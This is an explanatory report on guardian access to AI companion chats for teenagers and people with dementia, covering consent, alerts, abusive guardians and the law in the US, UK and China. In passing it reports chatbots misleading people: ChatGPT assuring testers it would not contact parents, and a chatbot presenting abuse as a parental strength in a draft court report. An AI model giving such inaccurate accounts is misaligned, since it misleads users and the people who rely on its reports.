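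An early warning could help the man a great deal. If an infection suddenly makes him more confused, his daughter could call a doctor that day. But his son could use a falling score to argue that he should no longer live alone, and the man might have thought he was only chatting about the shops. At a memory clinic, he would know that someone was testing him. Letting ElliQ tell his daughter when he feels ill is different from letting it measure his decline, so a company should ask him about each separately.

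The score could also be wrong. He might describe a shopping trip from two years ago as if he had made it that morning, and so appear more capable than he is. The AI may also fail to ask what it should. In Viranda and colleagues' study, ARC covered about 91% of the required elements in mood check-ins, but only about 54% in sessions on physical health. The conversations were often coherent anyway, so a relative who saw only the result could easily miss the omissions.

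### Confused statements that relatives take as fact

Suppose the man tells his AI companion that nobody has visited him all week, though his daughter has come every morning. His son, reading "No visitors this week, feeling lonely" in an app, may ring his sister and ask where she has been.

The summary makes the mistake worse by reporting what the man said as fact. "He said that nobody had visited" would be more accurate and hardly any longer. His family should also know that he said it, because he may well feel lonely by the afternoon even though his daughter was there at breakfast.

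Relatives can also dismiss a true statement from a man with cognitive impairment because he is often confused. If he says that he fell or that his chest hurts, someone should check, even if he said the same last week and was wrong. A sensible rule is to weigh the effort of checking against the harm that ignoring him could cause. His daughter can look for a bruise in a minute, and an untreated injury could be serious.

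It also matters who raised the subject. If the AI companion asked, "Have you been on your own all week?", a user with dementia may simply have agreed. A summary would probably leave out the question, so when a report contains an alarming remark or an accusation against a relative, the person dealing with it may need to read the few lines around it. That would expose much less than the whole week's transcript.

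### Reminding someone that sharing is on

Most adults in the survey by Berridge, Porwal and colleagues wanted technology to remind them now and then what it collects. Someone with dementia needs such reminders even more. But reminders had drawbacks for two of Meng and colleagues' participants. A 65-year-old man said that because the system notified him it was recording, "I don't dare to say everything." A 69-year-old man heard a similar notice, didn't understand what recording meant, and felt uneasy.

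The first man's caution is partly a sign that the notice worked. He knew he was being recorded and chose his words accordingly, as an adult is entitled to do, though he may also have lost a chance to talk about something that troubled him. The second man was worse off, because he was uneasy but did not know about the recording. A notice that named a person and an action, such as "Your daughter Anna can read what we say", might have helped him more because it is easier to grasp than "This conversation is being recorded".

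A man who talks to his AI companion nine times before noon would soon tire of a reminder before every conversation. The companion could give one at the first conversation of the day, and another just before it passes something on: "You said you slept badly. Shall I tell Anna?" He can answer without remembering any earlier permission, as long as he understands a short question about something he has just said. However, he may refuse when his daughter ought to know. The family could agree with him in advance on a few exceptions, such as a fall, when the companion could tell him it was sending a message instead of asking first.

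These questions also become less frequent if less information is shared. Sharing only reports of missed tablets and falls would require a few reminders a week, while sharing every conversation would require almost constant ones. If the man finds constant reminders unbearable, that is a good reason to share less rather than switch off the reminders, because switching them off would not reduce what is shared.

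### When several relatives want access

A teenager usually has one or two parents, but an old man may have several children, a neighbour with a key and a paid care worker. ElliQ gives the full app to a primary contact, while AloneAssist sends everyone the same summary. ElliQ's arrangement protects the man's privacy better, but it gives one relative a lot of influence. If his daughter is the primary contact, his son may have to rely on her for news. With AloneAssist, the son and daughter read the same thing, but a neighbour who only agreed to feed the cat may also learn that the man has been crying.

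The man may want different people to know different things. He might be happy for his daughter to know about his tablets and his son to know about an unpaid bill. He might also tell the companion that one of them disappoints him, and not want the other to read it. Viranda and colleagues' ratings are of limited use here, because their "care partner" could be a relative or a home aide. Someone who would share a life story with a daughter might refuse to share it with a paid aide, and the average rating wouldn't show that difference.

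It would be better to ask a cognitively impaired adult about one person and one subject at a time. They can probably answer "Who should know if you miss your tablets?", but "Who may access your data?" is harder, and relatives may answer it for them. One of Meng and colleagues' participants said that her son had chosen some of her settings. That may have helped her, but it also let him decide how much of her information he might receive.

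### How strong the evidence is

Relatives often describe what people with dementia want, so it matters who actually answered the researchers' questions.

| Study | Who spoke for themselves | Whom others spoke for |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, on AI systems | 22 people with mild impairment, nine with moderate | Three with moderate impairment, 11 with severe |
| Viranda and colleagues, on a voice assistant | 80 older adults, mostly with good memory and thinking | Nobody |
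| Berridge and Wetle, on home monitoring | Ten mothers with no sign of dementia, and ten adult children | Nobody |
| Berridge, Turner and colleagues, on planning for technology | 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, alongside their carers | Nobody |

Nobody with severe impairment spoke for themselves in any of these studies. Some could not have been interviewed, but researchers can also observe how someone behaves when a companion talks about sharing, including whether they turn away or cover the microphone. The evidence about companion robots is particularly limited because some people in the planning study were unsure what such a robot could do.

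There is much more research on children, including large surveys, hundreds of studies of parental monitoring and direct tests of ChatGPT's alerts. Families choosing an AI companion for an older person rely mostly on the makers' own descriptions. Berlinger and colleagues note that long-term data on older adults' use of AI do not yet exist. Without such data, researchers can't say whether a family app leads relatives to visit more or less, or whether older people confide less once they know about the app.

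The dementia research is ahead of the research on children in one respect, because Meng and colleagues asked the people being overseen how it felt, while Driscoll and colleagues asked only parents about children's chats. But neither of the two 2026 studies of older adults compared what relatives received with what the person had said, or followed anyone as dementia got worse. They also left out younger adults with intellectual disabilities. The 30-year-old woman whose mother reads her messages is also too young for ElliQ, so she would probably use a general chatbot with no family app.

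Researchers could test the summaries fairly cheaply. People with mild dementia could agree to let an AI companion record their conversations at home for a week. Software would summarise each conversation, and soon afterwards the person would go through the summary with a carer and mark anything wrong, misleading or too private to pass on. The carer could correct factual errors, but only the person with dementia could say which true statements they would rather have kept private.

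## When the guardian is abusive, exploitative or wrongly identified

Giving someone a guardian's view of conversations means trusting that person to act for the dependent. Most guardians will, but a father may be the person his daughter is afraid of, and a son with power of attorney may be taking his father's savings. Separated parents may want evidence to use against each other in court. Some parents are kind about everything except one subject, such as their son's sexuality or his loss of faith. The "mother" on a linked account may be a stranger the child met online.

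### How often the abuser is a relative

American child protection agencies identified 532,228 victims of abuse or neglect in 2024, or 7.2 in every 1,000 children. *The Nation's Children* (2026), CWLA's digest of official data, reports that 76.3% of the perpetrators were parents. The National Criminal Justice Training Center counts victims instead, and finds that one or both parents maltreated 89% of them. The figures can differ because one perpetrator can have several victims.

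Both shares are high partly because of how maltreatment is defined. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2022* explains that the federal minimum definition covers harm by "a parent or caretaker". An assault by a stranger may therefore not count. About two-thirds of the 2024 cases were neglect, and a neglectful parent may be more likely to ignore an alert than to punish the child for it.

The official rate also leaves out abuse that nobody has discovered. And abusive families would receive a disproportionate share of alerts, because a teenager who is being hurt at home has more reason than most to talk about wanting to die. In the earlier invented example of safety alerts, parents received 1,520 correct alerts a month. If only one in 20 went to a parent whom the teenager had good reason to fear, that would be 76 teenagers a month.

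The Administration for Community Living's *2023 Adult Maltreatment Report* gives the relationship of 41,531 perpetrators to their victims in 31 American states. About four in five victims nationally were 60 or older.

| Perpetrator's relationship to the victim | All maltreatment | Financial and other exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Son or daughter | 23.4% | 21.7% |
| Husband, wife or partner | 11.3% | 2.9% |
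| Other relative | 23.8% | 24.5% |
| No family relationship | 35.7% | 40.7% |
| Unknown | 5.8% | 10.1% |

Relatives and partners were therefore responsible for 58.5% of all maltreatment and about half of exploitation. Paid carers who are not relatives would fall under "no family relationship", along with neighbours and swindlers, so the table understates how often the culprit looks after the victim. *Elder abuse commonly committed by relatives, study indicates* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2019) describes a study of calls to an elder-abuse helpline, in which financial abuse was the most common kind that callers attributed to family members, at 61.8%. Those calls were allegations and may not have been investigated.

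### A girl who says she fears her father

For its tests, the Youth AI Safety Institute invented Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father. Testers posing as Amara wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now", and then added that this might be fine.

Teenagers also say their parents will kill them over something as minor as a cracked phone. A reviewer with only a few lines of text can't tell whether Amara is describing violence or ordinary anger, but has to decide within the hour whom to tell.

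| Who is told | If her father is violent | If her father is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Her father | He may attack her when she is already suicidal | The person nearest to her can stay with her and lock away the tablets |
| Another adult, such as an aunt | Someone she trusts can fetch her, unless the aunt rings him first | Help takes longer to arrive, and he may resent being left out |
| A crisis service | A trained person can help without telling him, if she is willing to talk | The same, but nobody is in the room with her |
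| Nobody | She faces both dangers alone | He is asleep next door and knows nothing |

Suppose that alerting a violent father would do nine times as much harm as alerting the aunt instead of a safe father. The aunt is then the better choice whenever the chance that he is violent is above one in ten, the point at which the expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). But if the only alternative to alerting the father is alerting no one, Amara could die because a safe father wasn't told. The two mistakes might then be equally bad, and the reviewer should alert him unless he is more likely than not to be violent.

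The ratio of nine is invented, but the comparison shows why a second adult is so valuable. A reviewer who can turn to an aunt only has to think that Amara might be telling the truth, not believe her.

If she has named a second adult, the reviewer should alert that person, explain her fear and ask them not to contact her father first. Meanwhile, the chatbot should give her a crisis line and ask whether she is safe where she is. If the danger is immediate, the provider should call the emergency services and pass on what she said about her father, because otherwise the police may call him first.

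ChatGPT can't currently follow this plan, because it alerts only the one linked parent, and OpenAI's rules make no exception for a teenager who fears that parent. Unlinking the accounts would also notify her father. When OpenAI launched parental controls, it said it was working out when to contact the emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. That provision would not apply if her violent father answered his phone.

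OpenAI already lets adults choose who hears about them through Trusted Contact, and it could let teenagers name a second adult in a similar way. The linked parent should not see the name, because an abusive father could punish his daughter for choosing her aunt, or pressure the aunt. Some parents would object to a hidden contact, but the contact would receive nothing unless there was a serious danger and the teenager had said they were afraid of the parent.

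A teenager might also falsely say that her father is violent to stop him from being alerted. Under this plan, the lie would only send the alert to someone else, so she would gain much less from it than if the system responded by alerting nobody.

### When one fact is the danger

A boy may tell a chatbot that he wants to die because his parents would throw him out if they knew he was gay. His parents may be the people best able to keep him alive that night, as long as they don't learn the reason. They should probably receive an alert about suicide risk that leaves out the cause. The same applies to a girl who has stopped believing in her family's religion.

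The extra context that would have reassured the mother in Maya's case could therefore be disastrous here. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, parents wanted notifications to include context, not just keywords. Before adding any, a reviewer would have to ask whether it could endanger the child. Even an alert without context may lead a father to demand an explanation, so the boy should know exactly what it said and that he doesn't have to tell his parents the rest.

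Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, found similar concerns when they showed chatbot replies to 19 American practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. One warned that advising a pregnant teenager to talk to her parents could be life-threatening in some communities. Another criticised a chatbot that told a hungry child to speak to a parent, since an addicted parent might take this as an accusation. But when a chatbot told a child to talk to their mother, one practitioner thought the advice could be very dangerous and another endorsed it. If trained practitioners disagree about the same reply, a company's reviewers will also disagree about such cases.

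### Whether the system would notice

Amara states her fear openly, but many children mention abuse in passing, describe it as happening to a friend, or disclose it and then take it back. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 174 categories from 17 safety classifiers, benchmarks and policies. Of the 144 defined clearly enough to classify, 104 concerned what the AI says and 25 concerned what the user intends. None concerned a child reporting that another person was hurting them.

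The researchers also sent five invented messages to six popular chatbots. In one, a child asks for help with homework and mentions an injury from home. No chatbot asked the open, neutral questions that trained interviewers use after a partial disclosure. All six recognised the harm when a child reported the abuse of a named friend and wanted to keep it secret, but they did much worse when a child mentioned her own situation in passing. The test produced only 30 responses, and companies may use internal categories that they don't publish. Still, a system without a category for such disclosures has no reliable way to warn a reviewer that the person about to receive an alert may be causing the harm.

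Follow-up questions could help, and several practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study wanted chatbots to ask more. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, however, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to crisis-level prompts contained a question before its teen version launched, and only 13% did afterwards.

### What a check at linking can establish

OpenAI's identity checks can delay the linking of accounts by several hours. Its representative defended them by asking Tech Times UK to imagine the company connecting a teenager to the wrong parent or to "a bad actor". The concern is reasonable. A stranger with a linked account couldn't read a girl's chats, but he would learn from an alert that she was vulnerable, and he might be able to turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content.

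However, the Institute's testers linked more than a dozen invented teenagers to parent accounts, so OpenAI's checks can't have established that anyone was their parent. The checks may still stop simpler mistakes, such as sending an invitation to the wrong number.

Stronger checks would establish more, but each has a gap. A code sent to a phone shows who is holding the phone, and an identity document shows an adult's name and age, but neither shows that the adult is responsible for the child. A birth certificate can show that a man is a child's father, but not that a court has since forbidden him to contact the child. Requiring one would also exclude many people who are raising a child. Figures from the Child Welfare League of America imply that about 2.1 million American grandparents are responsible for grandchildren who live with them. A recent court order is better evidence of who may make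 decisions, though few families have one and a later order can replace it.

The child's acceptance of the link is useful evidence, but a groomed child will accept gladly, and a child who is afraid of her father may not dare refuse. Documents cannot show whether he treats her kindly either.

When parents separate, the one who linked first receives the alerts and may later lose custody. Asking the teenager privately once a year whether the link should continue would catch some of these cases. But it would not stop a parent from using an alert in court as evidence that the child is unsafe in the other parent's home.

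Linking the wrong adult to an account does more harm if the guardian view shows more. The CHATBOT Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations. The digital rights group EFF points out that companies would need a practical way to verify that an adult is the teenager's parent, and that other people could get hold of the record through a family dispute or a compromised account. An impostor with transcripts would learn whom a girl trusts and what she is ashamed of, while alerts alone might tell him one or two facts about her.

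### An old man's money

The 78-year-old's son has a power of attorney, a document that most teenagers' parents lack. But it proves only that he may act for his father, and depending on its terms, it may also give him the means to empty his father's account.

Suppose the man tells his companion, "The boy had me sign something for the bank, and now my money's gone." He may be right, or he may have forgotten a routine transfer. If the son is stealing and the service sends him its summary, he learns that his father has noticed. A report should never go first to the person it accuses, so this one should go to the daughter. She may have her own interest in the inheritance, which is a reason to let her father name somebody outside the family as well.

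Asking the man "Shall I tell your son?" works badly if he is afraid of what his answer could lead to. An expert on ageing told 29News that victims depend on their carers and may wonder who would look after them (*Warning signs of elder abuse and how to report it*, 2026). She advised families to arrange another carer before reporting the current one. Abusers may also threaten to withhold food or care if the victim tells anyone, according to ATrain Education's training course *Elders and Their Care Today*. So if the companion can tell when the man is alone, it should ask him such questions then.

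American states also have adult protective services, which investigate abuse of older and disabled adults. According to the Administration for Community Living, 61.2% of investigations begin within a day. A victim can decline help unless a court has found him unable to make sound decisions about his health and safety. A report would therefore give the man an independent person to talk to without necessarily taking the decision away from him.

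### What therapists, schools and doctors do

American therapists must notify child protection authorities if they reasonably suspect abuse, even if the child objects. Briefly's *Navigating Child Abuse and Neglect Disclosures*, a summary of advice to therapists, says they should also explain the limits of confidentiality, listen to the child's fears and plan a safe report with the child. Teachers and doctors generally have the same duty to report. A doctor can also examine an injury and speak to the patient alone, and a teacher may see the child every day for months. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) notes that ChatGPT was not bound by the reporting rules for human therapists.

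An AI provider could adopt three parts of this practice. It could take its concern to an independent agency before raising it with the suspected parent, involve the child in deciding how to do so safely, and tell her in advance what it can't keep private. The warning could discourage her from confiding, though, and one of Cha and colleagues' practitioners thought that telling children that school staff must report abuse would terrify most of them into silence. But a child who learns of the rule only after confiding can't take it into account when deciding whether to confide. She might find it less frightening to hear who would contact her and what they would ask than to read that the service is a "mandated reporter".

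A provider should not copy the threshold of reasonable suspicion. Child protection agencies received about 4.1 million referrals in 2024 and accepted only half for a response. Egal and Taskin warn that software sensitive enough to catch real disclosures would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints, such as a child saying their father shouted, and that the burden would fall most heavily on families the system already serves badly. The provider also has less evidence than a teacher, because it has never seen the child.

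The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* proposes a narrower rule for people who plan violence on chatbots. A person would review each case, and the provider would refer only credible, specific and imminent threats, with discretion over the rest. For abuse, a similar rule would cover "he's coming upstairs with the belt" but not "my dad yelled at me". Ongoing abuse is seldom imminent when a child mentions it, so the provider would also need to offer the child a helpline or a youth charity, where someone trained could ask more.

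### Whether a company should judge families

Many people will think that a technology company should not decide which parents to trust. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* argues that parents already have too few tools to monitor or control their children's AI. Some parents whom Driscoll and colleagues interviewed objected to chatbots that take "parents from the loop". A reviewer hears only the child's side, often when the child is most upset, and could mistake a strict or devout father for a dangerous one. If the reviewer is wrong, a loving parent may not learn that his daughter is suicidal, and he can't appeal a decision he doesn't know about.

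Software would be an even worse judge. The Safe & Together Institute's *When AI Thinks for Humans, Children Die* describes a child protection worker in Australia who used ChatGPT to draft a court report. A father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, and the chatbot presented the doll as one of the parents' strengths. The organisation, which campaigns on domestic violence, also warns that AI can mistake abuse after a separation for ordinary conflict between parents.

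These are good reasons to limit what the company decides. It should never rule that a father is abusive, and his religion, strictness or politics should not count against him. But if Amara says he will hurt her, alerting him anyway is also a judgement about her family, and a riskier one. The company can instead send that single alert to her second adult or the emergency services, and leave child protection workers to find out whether she was right. They can speak to her father, and he can challenge what they decide. The company should record why it did not alert him, so that an independent reviewer can check whether it withholds alerts from guardians too often.

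## What the law lets guardians see

In the United States, a company may be breaking the law if it refuses to show a father what his 11-year-old daughter told a chatbot, even if he is violent, though it can usually refuse if she is 14. The law treats three questions separately. American federal law concentrates on whether a guardian can demand the record, British rules on whether the child must be told about a guardian's access, and China's new rules on whether a provider must offer a guardian view to people who haven't asked for one. Nearly all of these duties fall on companies, and they don't stop a parent from reading the conversations on a child's phone.

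### The right to review a young child's data

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives American parents rights over data that companies collect from children under 13. It covers commercial services aimed at children, and general services that know a particular user is under 13. When a parent asks, the review rule, eCFR's *Right of parent to review personal information provided by a child*, requires a company to describe the kinds of information it collects from children, let the parent stop further collection or have the data deleted, and provide "a means of reviewing any personal information collected from the child". The company may close the account of a child whose parent refuses collection.

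The rule's definitions fit AI conversations, although it was not written for them. In eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, personal information includes a recording of a child's voice and anything about the child that a company collects from her online and combines with an identifier, such as a customer number. A talking toy's transcript, stored under a child's account, would normally qualify. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule, and its staff guidance, *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*, lists connected toys, smart speakers and voice assistants among the services covered.

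The right covers what the company collected from the child, so it may not extend to the AI's replies, which come from the company. Read literally, the rule would let a father see his 7-year-old's question about where else she could jump from, but not the robot's suggestion of the roof. Some replies repeat enough of what a child said to count as information about her, and several toy makers show parents both sides anyway. Still, the legal minimum exposes the child's words and may leave out the AI's, which is close to the opposite of what the arguments for a child's privacy support.

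A parent can also review only what still exists. The FTC staff guide says that companies needn't keep data in case a parent asks for it later. They should keep it only as long as they reasonably need it, and if they have deleted it, they can tell the parent so. A mother who asks Curio for a conversation from four months ago won't get it, because Curio keeps conversations for at most 90 days.

Before showing anyone the data, the company must make sure the person asking is a parent, without making the process unduly burdensome. "Parent" includes a legal guardian, but a grandmother raising a child without a court order has a less certain claim. If the company follows reasonable procedures in good faith and still gives the data to the wrong person, the rule protects it from liability under federal and state law. This protection encourages companies to answer parents, but it does little for a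 child whose conversations went to an impostor.

The review rule has no exception for a parent the child fears, and it applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". If an 11-year-old told a chatbot that her father beats her, and he then asked for the record, the company would have no clear ground for refusing. She would be better protected if the company hadn't kept the conversation, but then a child protection worker couldn't see it either.

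Other families fall outside the rule. A general-audience service that asks users their age neutrally can rely on the answer, so if a 10-year-old claims to be 20, his parents have no right of review until the company learns his real age. Nonprofits such as Khan Academy are generally exempt, so the law probably has little to do with Khan Academy's guardian view, one of the fullest on the market. Schools can consent to educational services on parents' behalf, and the company must then let the school review the data. FTC staff only advise schools to consider letting parents see it too.

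COPPA requires a company to be able to answer a parent's review request, but not to build a page of transcripts that parents can open at any time. The review rule also doesn't require anyone to tell the child that a parent has looked.

### The child's own right to see the record

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it give the right to ask a company for a copy of personal data to the person the data describe, even if that person is a child. The 15-year-old could ask for her chats and for the labels and estimates the company has attached to her account, which she can't normally see. The company usually has a month to answer.

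Her mother has no separate right to the same data. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises companies to consider whether a child is mature enough to understand her rights. If she is, the company should usually reply to her. A parent may ask on her behalf if she agrees, or if this is clearly in her best interests. Scottish law presumes that a child of 12 or over is mature enough, while England has no fixed age.

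The parents of a 7-year-old can therefore often get his transcript in Britain, as they can in America, but for a different reason. COPPA gives the right to the parent, whereas under the GDPR the parent uses the child's right for the child's benefit. A father who wants the transcript to use in a custody dispute has a much weaker claim under the GDPR, at least if the company knows why he is asking.

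Other people's rights also limit the right to a copy. Before giving the girl's mother the conversation about Maya, a company would have to consider removing the details of Maya's health, even though the rest of the conversation makes less sense without them.

These rules are separate from the age at which a child can consent to an online service's use of her data, which is 13 in the UK and between 13 and 16 in EU countries. That age determines whether the company needs a parent's permission to process the data, not whether the parent may read what the child types.

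### Telling a child that a parent is watching

The UK has the clearest rule about telling children they are being monitored. Its Children's Code covers online services that children are likely to use, and the eleventh standard, ICO's *Parental controls*, applies to any such service that lets a parent monitor a child's activity or location. The service should give the child an "obvious sign" whenever monitoring is active, such as an icon that lights up, and explain the monitoring in a way that suits the child's age.

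The standard doesn't require companies to offer parental controls, and applies only to those that do. The ICO accepts that these tools can help parents protect their children. But it warns that persistent monitoring may weaken a child's sense of having a private space, and so affect how she develops her identity. It also cites the privacy article of the UN children's convention.

The recommended explanations change with age:

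| Age | What the ICO suggests, besides a clear sign |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Audio or video telling the child that a parent hears what she does online, to help keep her safe |
| 6–9 | The same, with help for parents in explaining the service and discussing privacy |
| 10–12 | The same, with material about privacy that the child can use alone |
| 13–17 | Audio, video or text about the balance between the parent's role and the child's privacy |

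At every age, the company should also tell parents about the child's right to privacy. The suggestions are only a starting point, and companies can design their own.

The ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they apply data protection law, though it is not itself a law. The ICO's audit guide *Parental controls* warns that a service risks breaching the UK GDPR's requirement of fairness and transparency if its users don't know about the monitoring. It also tells companies to remove the controls automatically when a child turns 18 and to inform both the child and the parent.

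The standard suits a page of transcripts or topics better than it suits safety alerts, because alert software may check every message while the parent receives nothing for years. On a cautious reading, the sign should be on for as long as an alert could go out, but children soon stop noticing a sign that never changes. The sign also doesn't show a 13-year-old whether his father reads every word or would hear only about a suicide threat, so the age-appropriate explanation matters more.

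ChatGPT's assurance to testers that it would not contact a teenager's parents would also be a problem under the ICO's approach. A company would hardly make the monitoring clear by lighting up an icon while its chatbot gave that answer.

### American chatbot laws and bills

American states have passed laws on companion chatbots faster than Congress has, but the main duties in the early laws don't let parents see their children's conversations. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers AI that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), which compares Chinese and American rules, lists an operator's duties under the law to users it knows are minors. The operator must tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps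 to prevent sexually explicit material. It must also have a procedure for referring suicidal users of any age to a crisis service.

All of these messages go to the user. If the 15-year-old writes that she wants to die, the duties on that list require the operator to refer her to a hotline, but not to tell her mother. From July 2027, operators must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on matters such as how they detect and respond to suicidal users. These reports will contain figures that parents have been asking for, but nothing about any individual child.

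*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) notes that SB 243 also gives users a right to sue for damages. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to produce conversations, which gives parents a way to see the record, but only after something has gone wrong.

California has since changed this law through SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It amends part of the companion-chatbot law and adds a new chapter on children's safety, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). It followed AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, AB 1064 would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual talk. That bill would have restricted the product without letting guardians see conversations.

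*A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, calls SB 1119 Adam's Law and describes it as the most comprehensive protection in the country for children who use chatbots. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the package Newsom signed includes limits on chatbot sessions. A session limit restricts the child's use but need not give her parents any information. Summaries of SB 243 written before September are no longer a reliable guide to what Californian parents can expect.

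Two bills in Congress would give parents much more. The CHATBOT Act would give them a full record of a teenager's conversations. The CHAT Act, as senators introduced it in September 2025, would require companies to link a minor's companion account to a parent's and to tell the parent immediately about any conversation involving suicidal thoughts.

The duty would set a legal deadline, but the words "any" and "immediately" would leave a human reviewer little discretion or time. In the earlier invented example, software without reviewers was right about one alert in four. A duty this broad could lead to a lower share of correct alerts, because a school essay about Sylvia Plath also involves suicidal thoughts.

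### China's draft and final rules

China has gone furthest in requiring companies to give guardians a view. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). The final measures, issued with four other departments in April 2026, took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所) has translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Several of the draft's duties survived in the final measures, but often in a weaker or different form.

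| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to a minor's guardian | Safety alerts in real time | Safety alerts, with no mention of real time |
| Guardian's view of ordinary use | Summary information about the minor's use | An overview of the minor's use |
| Guardian's consent | For any minor using emotional companionship | For under-14s; no minor may have a virtual partner or relative |
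| Deleting a minor's history | The user or the guardian can ask | The user can copy or delete it; no separate right for the guardian |
| A user who threatens suicide | A person takes over the chat, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider steps in with help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Older users' emergency contacts | Required at registration, and told of danger to life, health or property | No special rule, but a general duty covers users of all ages |

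The draft refers to summary information about the minor's use of the service, which is vaguer than the summaries of chat records that Singer and Sheehan wrote guardians could receive. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) similarly describes the final duty as letting parents view summaries of usage. A company could plausibly comply with a weekly count of hours and characters, much like Character.AI's old email, and show no topics. Neither the draft nor the final rules give guardians a right to transcripts.

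Dropping the human takeover was probably wise. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Removing "real time" was less clearly an improvement, though the final measures still require providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact promptly when a life is at risk.

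The article on older people now requires only guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings, answers to their questions and requests for help, and protection of their legal rights. The requirement on emergency contacts has moved to the general rules. Providers must ask users to register with necessary details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. They must call on that contact if a user faces or has suffered a major financial loss, or clearly shows that their life is in danger. The measures make no exception for a contact who caused the loss, so a company could end up contacting a son who is emptying his father's account.

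The draft would also have banned services from imitating an older user's relatives. The final measures ban virtual relatives only for minors, so a widower could legally talk to an imitation of his wife. His daughter might want to know about that, but the measures don't entitle her to an overview of his use. Providers may not give users' conversations to third parties unless the law provides for it or the person who holds the rights clearly agrees.

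The measures apply only to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless these involve such interaction. The draft did not require the emotional interaction to be continuing.

The line is hard to apply to a general chatbot that a teenager starts using for chemistry and ends up confiding in. Before the rules were final, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed a test, which Singer and Sheehan describe. A conversation would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the AI actively recognises emotions, those emotions affect its replies, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style. Many of the 15-year-old's late-night conversations might count as emotional under this test, while her homework would not. The final measures don't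 include the test, and a company would have to monitor her conversations closely to apply it.

Some companies avoided the problem by closing their companion features. ByteDance and Alibaba removed theirs from the chatbots Doubao and Qianwen on the day the measures took effect, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Tencent had removed its own two weeks earlier. Teenagers can still confide in a chatbot without a companion feature. If that service counts as a question-and-answer tool, their parents may have no overview of how they use it.

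The fines are modest. Chinese regulators can fine a provider that refuses to correct a violation up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone comes to harm, unless another law already sets a punishment. They can also order a service to stop, which would worry a large company far more. American companies can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation of COPPA.

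China's final measures require providers to tell users that they are talking to AI. Unlike Britain's code, they do not call for an obvious sign to children that a parent is monitoring them, so a Chinese teenager could be unaware that her father receives alerts about her.

### Authority over an adult's affairs

Being an adult's child does not in itself give someone the right to read that adult's conversations. In England and Wales, next of kin have no general power to decide for someone who lacks capacity. A relative needs a power of attorney or a court appointment, and either may cover only some decisions.

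England's Mental Capacity Act provides for two kinds of lasting power of attorney, one for property and money and one for health and welfare. A person signs them while he still has capacity. With his permission, the person he names can use the financial power straight away, but can use the welfare power only for decisions he can no longer make. If the 78-year-old's son holds only the financial power, he could manage the companion's subscription or investigate a suspicious payment. Reading what his father says about loneliness looks much more like a welfare matter.

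Even with the right power, the son must act in his father's best interests, which includes considering his father's past and present wishes and involving him in the decision as far as possible. He must also consider whether something less restrictive would work. If a report of missed tablets would deal with the worry, it is hard to justify taking a year of transcripts.

If no one holds a suitable power, the Court of Protection can make a single decision or appoint a deputy to make several. Under the Act, the court should prefer a single decision, and should keep a deputy's powers as narrow and short-lived as is practical. American states have similar arrangements under varying names. A court can appoint a legal guardian for someone's personal care, and often a separate conservator for their money. A judge may limit the appointment to certain decisions, so a legal guardian whose order concerns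 medical treatment can't assume it covers private conversations.

In England, the Act protects carers without formal authority from liability for acts of care if they reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that what they are doing is in his best interests. This might cover a daughter who checks whether the companion told her father the wrong dose, but it doesn't oblige the company to give her anything.

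### Whether a chatbot log is a message

Most American states have adopted a model law on digital records, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act of 2015. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to manage another person's affairs for that person's benefit, such as an attorney under a power of attorney or a conservator. The model law restricts fiduciaries' access to the content of someone's messages more than their access to other records.

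| Who asks | Content of messages | Other digital records |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a power of attorney | Only if the document expressly grants access to message content | Usually, even if the document grants only general authority |
| A court-appointed conservator | Not by default, even with an order for access to digital records | If the court grants access after an opportunity for a hearing |

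For email, the other records include a list of whom the person wrote to and when. A son with a general power of attorney could see that his father had exchanged 40 emails with a woman from the day centre, but could not read them.

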